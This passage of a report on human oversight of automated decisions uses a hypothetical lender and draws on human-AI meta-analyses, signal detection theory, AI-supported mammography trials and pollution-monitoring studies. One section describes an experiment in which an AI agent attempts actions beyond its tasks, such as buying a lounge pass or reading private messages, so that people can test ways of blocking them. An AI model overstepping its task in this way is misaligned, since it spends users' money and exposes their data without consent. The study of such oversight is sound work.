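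The average hides a split that matters more than the average itself. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
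| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their hypothesis is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. If it is right, it supports the idea behind learning to defer, which is that a lender gains from its reviewers only on files that they judge better than the software does, such as those with foreign invoices that the statement reader can't interpret. But the analysis compares whole experiments, not easy and hard cases within one experiment, so it cannot confirm that selecting cases has this effect.

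Only three of the 106 experiments tested dividing the work more directly, by assigning separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. In those three, the person and AI together did better on average than either alone (*g* = 0.22), but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been negative.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, combinations again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), so better models have not removed the problem. This time, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did significantly better on both comparisons, though those experiments may also differ from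 the rest in other ways.

AI agents carried out the new analysis, from the literature search to the statistics. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts what would happen at a particular lender.

The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. The 2026 finding need not conflict with Romeo and Conti's conclusion. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to follow it will raise their average score, even if they catch no more of its errors.

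### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a reviewer misses an error. She may be unable to tell wrong decisions from right ones, or she may be unwilling to object on the evidence she has. In the simplest version of the theory, each file gives her an impression of how suspicious it is, and she objects when that impression passes some threshold. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap. Her ability to tell them apart, called sensitivity or *d*, is measured as the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations.

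The best threshold for objecting depends on how common errors are. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, there are 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should object only if what she sees is at least 49 times as likely in a wrong decision as in a right one. If 12 percent are wrong, about seven times as likely is enough. A careful reviewer will therefore miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if she stays alert all day.

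For a reviewer who uses the best threshold, the theory gives:

```
catch rate                 = Φ( d/2 − ln(k)/d)
right decisions reversed   = Φ(−d/2 − ln(k)/d)

k = number of right decisions for each wrong one
Φ = share of a normal distribution that lies below a value
```

We can test the lender's invented figures against these formulas. In the earlier example, 2 percent of all files were wrong, as were 12 percent of the 10,000 files selected using a good score. A catch rate of 20 percent at the checkpoint implies a sensitivity of about 2.1.

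| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Catch rate | Errors corrected | Right decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, all 100,000 files | 2.1 | 20% | 400 | 175 |
| Selected files, same threshold as before | 2.1 | 20% | 240 | 16 |
| Selected files, threshold adjusted | 2.1 | 53% | 636 | 201 |
| Selected files, threshold adjusted and more time | 2.6 | 70% | 840 | 172 |

According to this model, most of the improvement from 20 to 70 percent would come from the reviewer's greater willingness to object, and the extra time would have to raise her sensitivity only from 2.1 to 2.6. But she has to know that the selected files are more often wrong. If she keeps her threshold from the checkpoint, she corrects fewer errors than before. The lender should therefore tell its reviewers roughly how many selected files are wrong, even if it hides each file's score.

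The model makes targeted review look promising, but it assumes that selected errors are as easy to recognise as the rest. It also assumes that the reviewer adjusts her threshold correctly, which real people may not do.

### Approving every step compared with answering alerts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came close to testing this. In the experiment, 113 people with no background in software supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

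One group approved or denied all 18 actions. For a second group, a language model first sorted the actions, letting eight necessary ones through and referring the other ten to the participants. Those ten included all seven actions that went too far, so overreach made up 70 percent of what the second group saw, compared with 39 percent for the first group.

| | Approve every action | Answer alerts |
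|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 |
| Requests for a decision | 18 | 10 |
| Total time on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Necessary actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |

The catch rate did not rise, although overreach was more common among the requests and participants spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8. In terms of the lender's break-even rule, the score selected every error, but targeting still caught slightly fewer. The gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, and Yan did not test these two groups against each other. Participants achieved roughly the same protection with 44 percent fewer interruptions.

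The results for necessary actions suggest one possible reason. People who reviewed every action blocked about 6 percent of the necessary ones, while those who answered alerts blocked about 11 percent of the necessary actions referred to them. The model probably referred the necessary actions that looked most like overreach, which would make the referred cases harder to tell apart. A good risk score for loans could have the same effect.

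Participants may also not have minded some of the overreach. Thirty of the 34 people who approved every step let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. The blocking rate therefore measures personal preference as well as vigilance. With only ten requests, participants also had little chance to learn how often the alerts were justified.

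A third group, of 35 people, set standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose whether the agent could always act, had to ask, or could never act. This group blocked the least overreach, about 40 percent. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action (95 percent confidence interval: 8 to 32). Some of the group were recruited in a later round without random assignment, but the gap was 25 points among those recruited in the first round.

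The rules themselves did little harm. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when asked, they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Every action in the private-data category was overreach, so a ban would have blocked no legitimate actions, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose one. Participants in all three groups reported high control, so a feeling of control is poor evidence that an arrangement works.

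The result also matters for rules such as the lender's R4, which hold a case for a person to decide. Such a rule protects the applicant only as well as that person does. The lender should block any action that it already knows nobody should approve.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examined a different arrangement, in which people check an agent's work from a record of its steps. In the first of its three studies, participants missed small but consequential errors even though the display listed every step, with summaries in between. An audit trail that is useful to investigators may therefore be poorly suited to reviewers.

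### Remedies

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training on automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing events the automation had failed to flag. They also found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. A second reader who sees the same proposal on the same screen may add less protection than the lender expects.

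There is only weak evidence that personal responsibility, one of the main arguments for a checkpoint, makes people check automation more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots also tended to remember confirming signals that had not been there. The lender should therefore rely on its log of opened files rather than on a reviewer's memory of what she checked.

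Practice may not be enough either. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. But they also mention British child welfare experts who did correct such advice.

Reviewers could also judge a case before they see the software's proposal. The proposal then cannot influence where they look, and they can see any disagreement when the two answers appear side by side. This requires the extra verification effort that Romeo and Conti favour. But every case takes as long as an unaided decision, so the lender would have time to do this only for the files it selects for review.

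Seeded test cases are wrong decisions that the lender plants among real ones, like the fictional threats in airport scanners. They are useful mainly for measuring how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 20 of 100 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for their catch rate is about 13 to 29 percent, provided the planted errors resemble real ones. Without such a test, the lender has little idea how many errors its reviewers miss.

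Seeding can also make reviewers more willing to object, because it makes errors more common. Suppose the lender plants 2,000 errors among its 100,000 files, which about doubles the number reviewers see. By the formulas above, a reviewer who adjusted to this would catch 31 percent of the real errors instead of 20 percent, or about 210 more. She would also reverse about 310 more correct decisions. Seeding on this scale is worth it only if a missed error does at least one and a half times as much harm as a wrongful reversal. It may well be worth it when a wrongful refusal would make somebody lose a home, but it probably isn't for a phone loan.

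### People under continuous monitoring

Continuous oversight also affects the staff whose work it records. A manager who knows that every decision is immediately visible may manipulate results less, but may also avoid sensible risks.

In *Potential Functional and Dysfunctional Effects of Continuous Monitoring*, Hunton, Mauldin and Wheeler (2008) report an experiment in which 72 experienced managers made business decisions under continuous or periodic monitoring, with either short-term or long-term incentives. With short-term incentives, continuous monitoring made managers less likely to change real business activities to improve reported earnings. With either type of incentive, however, it also made them less willing to continue a risky but viable project.

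These results are not usable as evidence, because the journal retracted the paper in 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015), Bentley University had concluded a year earlier that James Hunton fabricated the data in two other papers. The American Accounting Association then retracted 25 more papers from its journals, because his co-authors could not supply the data or confirm that the studies had taken place as described. The association found no sign that the co-authors had known of the misconduct.

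*Continuous monitoring and the status quo effect* (2010), a follow-up also by Hunton, seemed to replicate the finding with 61 managers. Its journal retracted it in November 2015, according to Retraction Watch. The retractions don't show that monitoring has no effect on risk taking, but they leave the evidence as it was before 2008, so neither paper can support a claim about the benefits or harms of continuous monitoring.

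Other experiments provide only partial evidence. *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality* studied internal auditors' willingness to report earnings manipulation. Continuous auditing made no significant difference to their willingness when managers had manipulated accounting entries. When managers had changed real business activities instead, auditors were more likely to report it if either auditing was continuous or the firm had separated internal auditors' two roles. Laura Wang, who used university students to study how often people must report on their performance, told CFO Dive that managers should weigh their need to monitor against the dangers of doing so "too frequently or obtrusively".

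None of these experiments had people reviewing automated decisions. The closest concern for the lender is that a reviewer will stop overruling the software if a dashboard shows her manager her override rate every day. That is plausible, and the lender could test it by showing managers the rates for some randomly chosen teams and not for others.

### What short tasks leave out

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most oversight research for being either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks with stand-in measures. The criticism fits most of the experiments described here. The automated systems in them also made errors far more often than the lender's 2 percent: the aid failed at 12 of 100 events in the flight simulation, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong in the mammography experiment, and seven of the agent's 18 actions went too far. If rarity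 makes people less willing to object, reviewers at work will catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did. But real reviewers can do harm and lose their jobs, which may make them more careful than students or online volunteers.

Yan's study also differs in duration, as participants finished in about 11 minutes on average. Such a short session cannot show whether a reviewer becomes more skilled or stops reading after a year, or whether colleagues who design the software take less care because they know someone will check it.

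The experiments also needed cases with known answers. In the translator's case, the right answer depended on invoices not in the file, and the reviewer could have found it by calling her. A laboratory task that supplies all the evidence on one screen cannot measure the value of that call. It also cannot show what happens when the reviewer's manager discourages overrides, as some managers did in the Polish employment offices.

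## Breast screening trials that use a risk score to allocate human readers

Evidence from breast screening avoids some of these limits. Practising radiologists look for a rare disease in real patients, and researchers can follow the women afterwards to find cancers that everyone missed. Several trials have also compared the lender's two options, which are to give every case equal human attention or to allocate attention by risk score.

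European programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. When they disagree, a third reader or a consensus meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as a biopsy. Recalling a healthy woman is a false positive. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a normal result and the next screening. Some interval cancers grew after the mammogram, so no reader could have seen them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reprints press material from *The Lancet*, gives an estimate that readers could have spotted 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers.

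Most of the trials test for non-inferiority, that is, whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a margin the researchers set in advance. If it meets that standard, a programme short of radiologists may adopt it simply because it takes less work.

### One reader or two

In the largest trial, MASAI, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), commercial software scored each examination in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The supplier had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2 percent scored 10.

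Besides allocating readers, the software marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or higher. The radiologists could see the score throughout, but were told to switch the marks on only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall anyone with a score in roughly the top 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
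| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared. In the AI-supported group, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives.

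*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result a year later. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval: 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate a rise of up to 20 percent. The upper end of the confidence interval is an 18 percent rise, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed.

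The trial found 12 percent fewer interval cancers with AI support, a difference that is not statistically distinguishable from no change. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41 percent of the time. A clearer difference was never very likely. If readers could have spotted 20 to 30 percent of the control group's 93 interval cancers, even perfect reading would have prevented only about 19 to 28 of them. Press coverage still presented the difference as a benefit. The *Lancet* material states that AI support reduces later cancer diagnoses by 12 percent, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the reduction clinically relevant.

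The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success, whether or not finding it helps the woman. Doctors diagnosed 420 screen-detected and interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the extra 65 probably had undetected counterparts in the control group. Some of those will turn up at a later screening, when they may be harder to treat. Others might never have caused illness, and a woman whose doctors find one of these is treated unnecessarily. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to 78.4 percent.

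Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the lowest grade of ductal cancer in situ, the type most likely to be harmless. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. Only longer follow-up can show how many of the women benefited.

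The trial's average may also hide a change over time. An earlier analysis of about 80,000 women found 244 cancers with AI support and 203 without, a 20 percent increase. Subtracting those figures from the final ones leaves 94 and 59 among the remaining 26,000 or so women, an increase of about 59 percent. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the software and perhaps came to trust it more. Chance could also explain the difference between the two periods.

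### When nobody reads the low scores

At least one person read every mammogram in MASAI, whereas the lender plans to let software decide most applications alone. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, was closer to the lender's plan. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports on the trial, in which software declared low-risk examinations normal without any human reading and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to the trial's CenterWatch entry, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, the plan was for people to read only examinations that scored above 7.

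The researchers applied both this strategy and standard double reading to the examinations of the same 31,301 women, a paired design that removes chance differences between two groups of women. With the AI strategy, radiologists' workload was 63.6 percent lower and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 9.0 to 20.6), and the strategy failed the non-inferiority test on that measure.

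The trial's abstract states that the recall rate "was not noninferior", but AuntMinnie's trade press article *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reported that recalls rose from 4.8 to 5.5 percent, "achieving noninferiority". Even the lowest plausible figure is a 9 percent increase in the recall rate, so too little data doesn't fully explain the failure. At these rates, the strategy recalled about seven more women for each additional cancer it found, compared with about one in MASAI.

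AITIC is still the best evidence here that a score can concentrate rare cases. If the workload fell by 63.6 percent, radiologists read roughly 36 percent of the examinations, and those contained more cancers than two readers had found in all of them. The share of cancers that the score selected was therefore higher than the lender's break-even rule required. That rule is hard to meet in breast screening because specialists who read every image already find most cancers. In MASAI's control group they found 74 percent of known cancers, so sending less than 74 percent of them to a reader would have detected fewer than double reading did, even if that reader never missed one.

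Recalls may have increased partly because of a local rule. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, explain that the Córdoba programme recalls a woman whenever either reader asks for it, with no third reader to settle disagreements. If the trial kept this rule, a woman was recalled even if a mark on the image convinced only one of the two readers. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary digital mammograms but remained stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture. The workload fell by about the same amount with both types of image.

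### Where the score enters the process

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study in north-east Scotland that compared 17 ways of using the same software. In the study, 10,889 women received ordinary double reading while the software ran without showing the readers its output. If the software flagged a woman for recall and the readers had decided against it, senior readers looked at her images again with the suspicious areas outlined. The researchers then used the software's stored outputs to simulate other arrangements.

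In one simulation, a second person read the mammogram only if the first reader or the software recommended a recall. This cut the workload by 37 percent and recalls by 12.2 percent, and still detected all 106 cancers that double reading had found. A second version used a different threshold and let the software replace the second reader when it and the first reader both recommended a recall. This cut the workload by 44 percent but missed one cancer. The first version's result is encouraging, but it is also compatible with a true loss of about 3 percent of cancers.

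Senior readers carried out the extra review in practice. They re-examined 1,345 cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. Four of the 11 had already gone to a third reader in the ordinary process. On its own, the review raised detection by 10.4 percent, recalls by 11.3 percent and workload by 6 percent. Combined with the simulated saving, it would have kept the higher detection, left recalls almost unchanged and reduced workload by 31 percent. This reduction assumes that one person decides each reviewed case, and it falls to 25 percent with two people and 19 percent with three.

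Simulations don't change how radiologists behave, but a radiologist who knows that software will act as second reader may look more or less carefully. De Vries and colleagues note that their method cannot fully capture this effect. They also had no follow-up data on interval cancers.

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies covering about a million examinations. Overall, AI changed neither detection nor recalls significantly, but the results differed according to its role:

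| Role of the software | Detection compared with usual reading | Recalls compared with usual reading | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides how many people read each case | 1.02 (0.98 to 1.07) | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.96) | Mostly 44 to 70% fewer first readings |
| Replaces one of the readers | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.05) | 1.12 (0.90 to 1.39) | Half the first readings, often many more disagreements |
| Only marks the image | 1.31 (0.90 to 1.91) | 0.97 (0.72 to 1.31) | No fewer readings |

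The first row makes allocation look safer than the evidence warrants. Eleven of the 13 studies were simulations on past data. Sossavi and colleagues explain that each allocation study had set its threshold to preserve the programme's past sensitivity, so the unchanged detection rate is unsurprising. Six of the 13 studies also counted only cancers that screening had found, so they could not show which cancers both methods missed.

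The second row shows how work can move from one stage to another. In two of the studies, software that replaced one reader disagreed with the other so often that the number of cases needing a further decision rose nearly fourfold or more. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the same substitution cut first readings by 46.4 percent but raised the readings needed to settle disagreements by 60.3 percent, saving 32.1 percent of reader time overall. Detection rose by at least 17.7 percent, but the software and one reader together missed 40 cancers that two human readers had found, 35 of which the researchers classed as high risk.

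### Allocation and marks

Most of the 76 additional cancers detected in MASAI must have come from something other than the allocation of readers, unless they were due to chance. If the score had only decided how many radiologists read each examination, without changing how they read it, more than nine in ten examinations would have had one reader instead of two, and none would have had more than two. Detection could hardly have risen, because a second reader mostly finds cancers that the first has missed.

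The marks are the obvious explanation, but the radiologists could also see the scores. Hernström and colleagues intended this to create a "beneficial bias" by making readers more willing to recall in high-risk cases and less willing in low-risk ones. Under signal detection theory, the lender's reviewers should make the same adjustment. The instruction about the top 1 percent and having fewer images to read may also have helped. MASAI changed all of these together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

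Despite the instruction, the readers recalled only 38.9 percent of the women in the highest-risk group, whereas the radiologists in the automation bias experiment often followed wrong suggestions. One reason for the difference may be that MASAI's readers had to form their own view before they switched on the marks.

Other studies changed fewer things at once:

| What changed | Source | Cancers found | Recalls | Readings |
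|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer second readings, simulated | de Vries and colleagues | No change | −12% | −37% |
| Extra review of cases the software flagged | de Vries and colleagues | +10% | +11% | +6% |
| Marks and scores shown, two readers for all | Elías-Cabot and colleagues | +54% | +13% | No change |
| One reader for most, with marks and scores | Hernström and colleagues | +29% | +8% | −44% |

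The third row comes from Córdoba before AITIC, and it compares women screened with AI support with similar women from earlier years. Other changes between the two periods could have contributed, so 54 percent is probably too high an estimate of what the marks achieved. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, also found better results when double reading had AI support. Sossavi and colleagues report that detection in that study was 17.6 percent higher with support, recalls were unchanged, and the median reading time fell from 67 to 39 seconds. The German study was observational, so the two groups of women may have differed.

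Allocation probably produced most of the saving in work, while the marks and scores probably produced most of the gain in detection. A lender that buys only a score to select files can therefore expect to save effort but not to find more errors, unless it uses the saved effort to look for them.

The lender planned to give reviewers five minutes on a selected file instead of 30 seconds. MASAI did not test this, since its high-risk examinations had two readers, like every examination in the control group. GEMINI's extra review comes closer, because it directed more human attention at 12 percent of cases. But the senior readers also saw outlined areas and had instructions to recall women even for subtle changes, so extra attention was only part of the difference. They spent 30 seconds or less on 63 percent of the cases, and found three of the 11 cancers in those cases.

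### From mammograms to loans and benefits

Some of these findings should apply to other automated decisions. The trials show that a risk score can concentrate rare cases well enough to save experts a great deal of work. They also show that people can quickly reject many of the software's suggestions when they have other information to check them against. Over half of the cases that GEMINI's senior readers dismissed showed no notable change from the woman's earlier mammograms, which the software could not take into account. A lender could similarly give its reviewers records that the credit model does not use.

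But the double reading in these trials is a much stronger checkpoint than the lender's. Two specialists examine the images without seeing a proposed answer, whereas the lender's reviewer sees a proposed refusal and has seconds to approve it. Targeted review might therefore improve on the lender's checkpoint more than it improves on double reading. It might also do worse, because a lender's risk score may be far less accurate than software trained on images with known diagnoses.

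Those diagnoses are the hardest thing for a lender to reproduce. In MASAI, the researchers identified cancers from pathology reports and a regional cancer registry, which also revealed cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed. No registry lists the people who would have repaid a loan that a lender refused, or the families who were entitled to a benefit that an agency denied. A lender could partly fill this gap by investigating a random sample of refusals, calling the applicants and collecting new documents. This would cost more than reading a file, and the sample would have to include refusals with low risk scores.

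A recall is also provisional. A woman recalled by mistake has further tests, which normally correct the error, although she may spend frightening days or weeks waiting. A refused loan application gets no second check unless the applicant appeals. The lender could copy this part of the screening design by asking for more evidence before sending a doubtful refusal.

When two radiologists disagree about a shadow, a biopsy can usually show whether it was cancer, but some other cases can't be settled even with complete evidence. Two benefits officers may agree on every fact about a claimant who spends four nights a week at her partner's flat and still disagree about whether the couple live together. If reviewers of selected cases reverse more decisions of this kind, an analyst cannot tell whether they are correcting errors or reading the rules differently until the agency has a panel or tribunal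 decide what the right answer was.

Loan applications, unlike tumours, can also be altered to get a lower score. If loan brokers learn the 30 percent limit in rule R4, some will adjust the income figures they submit. The temptation is greatest under an arrangement like AITIC's, where nobody reads a case with a low enough score, and smaller under MASAI's, where at least one person reads every case. A lender that leaves low-scored files unread needs its random sample partly for this reason. A score that works in a trial is likely to lose accuracy once applicants adapt.

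An average gain in screening or lending can hide a loss for one group. MASAI's AI-supported group had more cancers found overall than the comparison group but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can look subtle on a mammogram. That difference may well be due to chance. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they cannot check whether the benefit was equal across racial and ethnic groups. A lender that ran a similar trial would need to record enough about its applicants to see whether freelancers with foreign clients had lost human review without any benefit.

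Someone must also decide how much a human reader is worth. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme*, modelled the costs and benefits of keeping one, using accuracy figures from another Swedish trial. Their model predicts 1,535 cancer deaths among 100,000 women if software reads alone and 1,506 if one person reads alongside it. Software alone would save about £128 more per woman over her lifetime than software with one reader. If a year of healthy life is valued at £20,000, software alone is the more cost-effective option in the model. A benefits agency doing the same analysis would have to put a monetary value on avoiding a wrongful refusal, and the people it refuses would probably set that value higher than the agency would.

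Targeted review is the only part of continuous oversight that these trials test. None compared decisions made with and without an audit trail, or daily monitoring with a yearly audit. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, recommends continuous monitoring wherever programmes introduce such software, but the trial did not measure the effect of monitoring. The GEMINI researchers paused changes to the mammography machines because earlier work had suggested that such changes could affect the software's performance. This protected the trial from the kind of drift that a working programme would have to detect.

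A coding error in GEMINI ended staff sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29 percent of the total, never reached the software. The women were not harmed because two people were reading every mammogram anyway. In a programme that relies on scores to allocate readers, somebody has to notice when a score is missing and send the case to people. Under MASAI's fallback, the 342 examinations that the software failed to analyse went to standard double reading.

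## Field studies of continuous monitoring and of human overrides

Studies of air pollution provide the closest field comparison of continuous monitoring with occasional checks, because satellites can observe pollution even when the official instruments are off. These studies also record what happened when officials chose cases by their own judgment or overrode an automatic rule.

### Air quality on days without measurement

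The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires counties to keep airborne particles below a national limit. Particles are mostly measured by collecting filters by hand and analysing them in a laboratory, so the agency saves money by letting many sites take a reading only every sixth day. It publishes the dates before the year begins. A county that exceeds the limit faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway funding if the problem persists. Local officials therefore know which days will be measured and have good reason to want clean air on those days.

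Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle levels on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that measured pollution every sixth day. Levels were 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, which is about the difference between weekdays and weekends. Weekly habits can't explain the gap, because a six-day cycle falls on each day of the week in turn. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no regulatory limit. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared.

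The gap varied with the previous month's air quality, exceeding 7 percent when particles had been above the annual limit and almost disappearing after clean months. Local governments probably played a part. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were about 10 percent more likely on monitored days to begin a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. But by Zou's estimate, the schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings may explain little of the gap. It remains uncertain who else cut pollution on monitored days, and how.

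This is strong evidence that people behave differently when they expect a check, but weaker evidence that continuous monitoring would reduce pollution. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days rather than different monitoring systems. After a site closed, pollution rose on the days it used to monitor and hardly changed on the others. The overall rise, about 0.9 percent, was too small to distinguish from chance. If daily monitoring made every day as clean as a monitored day, average pollution around the six-day sites would fall by only about 1.3 percent. Even that may be optimistic, since a city that can persuade drivers to stay at home for a day may not be able to do so all year.

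Much of the benefit may also come from measuring a little more often. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and could have been due to chance, though Zou found signs of the same behaviour where no daily monitor was nearby. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year if it measured daily and $21,000 if it measured every sixth day, so six times as many readings cost only about twice as much.

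The lender's quarterly audit in the earlier comparison has the same weakness if staff know the date, because the auditor reads 900 decisions from a single day. Suppose the software gets 2 percent of decisions wrong, and the checkpoint reviewers normally correct 20 percent of those errors but 40 percent when they expect the auditor. Then 1.6 percent of decisions are usually still wrong after review, but the auditor will find errors in only 1.2 percent.

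The lender can avoid this more easily than the EPA can. The agency chose a fixed calendar partly because random dates would have complicated its filter collection. The lender's audit trail already holds every day's decisions, so the auditor can choose past dates that nobody could have predicted. This would remove the advantage of knowing the date in advance, and it would not require daily monitoring.

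### Three experiments in Gujarat

In Gujarat, India, overlapping teams of economists ran three experiments with the state pollution regulator. In each, they randomly selected which factories came under the new arrangement first or at all.

| Experiment | What changed for the treated plants | What could follow a bad reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inspections | Twice the usual rate of visits, with the extra ones at random | Sanctions, mostly for severe violations | Slightly better compliance |
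| Continuous monitors | The regulator received their readings in real time | Warnings, then a visit after four bad weeks | No detectable change in pollution |
| Emissions market | A cap on emissions, tradable permits and automatic fines | A fine for each kilogram above the plant's permits | Pollution 20 to 30 percent lower |

In a 2014 version of the first experiment's study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect a treated plant, and to cite it for a violation. However, it was no more likely to identify extreme polluters. The final version, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), described the improvement in compliance as slight. A lender that judges its oversight by the number of files its reviewers read could similarly overestimate how well that oversight works.

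When inspectors chose which plants to visit, half of the plants received less than one of these discretionary visits a year, while those the inspectors expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the experiment's data and used it to simulate other ways of assigning visits. In the simulations, visits assigned at the regulator's discretion reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants.

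This supports targeted review over random selection, though the targeting relied on an inspector's judgment rather than a risk score. It does not show that targeted review is better than a checkpoint. In the hypothetical lender example, that required reviews chosen by the score to find errors at about 2.9 times the random rate, so a threefold advantage would barely be enough, even if pollution and loan errors were comparable.

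The threefold figure also depends on the model, because the experiment never compared equal numbers of chosen and random visits. The treated plants received random visits on top of the usual ones, and these extra visits may have achieved little because most plants had little to fear from them. The regulator can impose large sanctions but typically reserves them for severe offences (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025, *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*), which a random visit is less likely to find. Consistent with this, Duflo and colleagues estimated in 2014 that an average inspection in the treated group cost a plant about half as much as one in the control group.

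Random visits are still useful, because inspectors who seldom go to half of the plants have little chance of learning that one of those plants has become much dirtier. The lender's random audit sample serves the same purpose for files with low scores.

### Continuous monitors without automatic fines

In the second experiment, a sensor in each chimney measured particles and sent the readings to the regulator. EPIC India, a research institute of the University of Chicago, describes a pilot with 373 plants in Surat. A lottery decided the order in which the plants joined.

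Every week the regulator identified the five plants with the worst readings. If one of them had exceeded the limit, the regulator sent it a text message and an email. If a plant stayed among the worst five, the regulator sent a letter in the second consecutive week, held a meeting in the third, and sent an inspector to take a sample by hand in the fourth. Only that sample could lead to a penalty, because Indian regulations did not allow penalties based on the sensor's readings. The regulator followed a parallel set of steps for plants that sent too little data.

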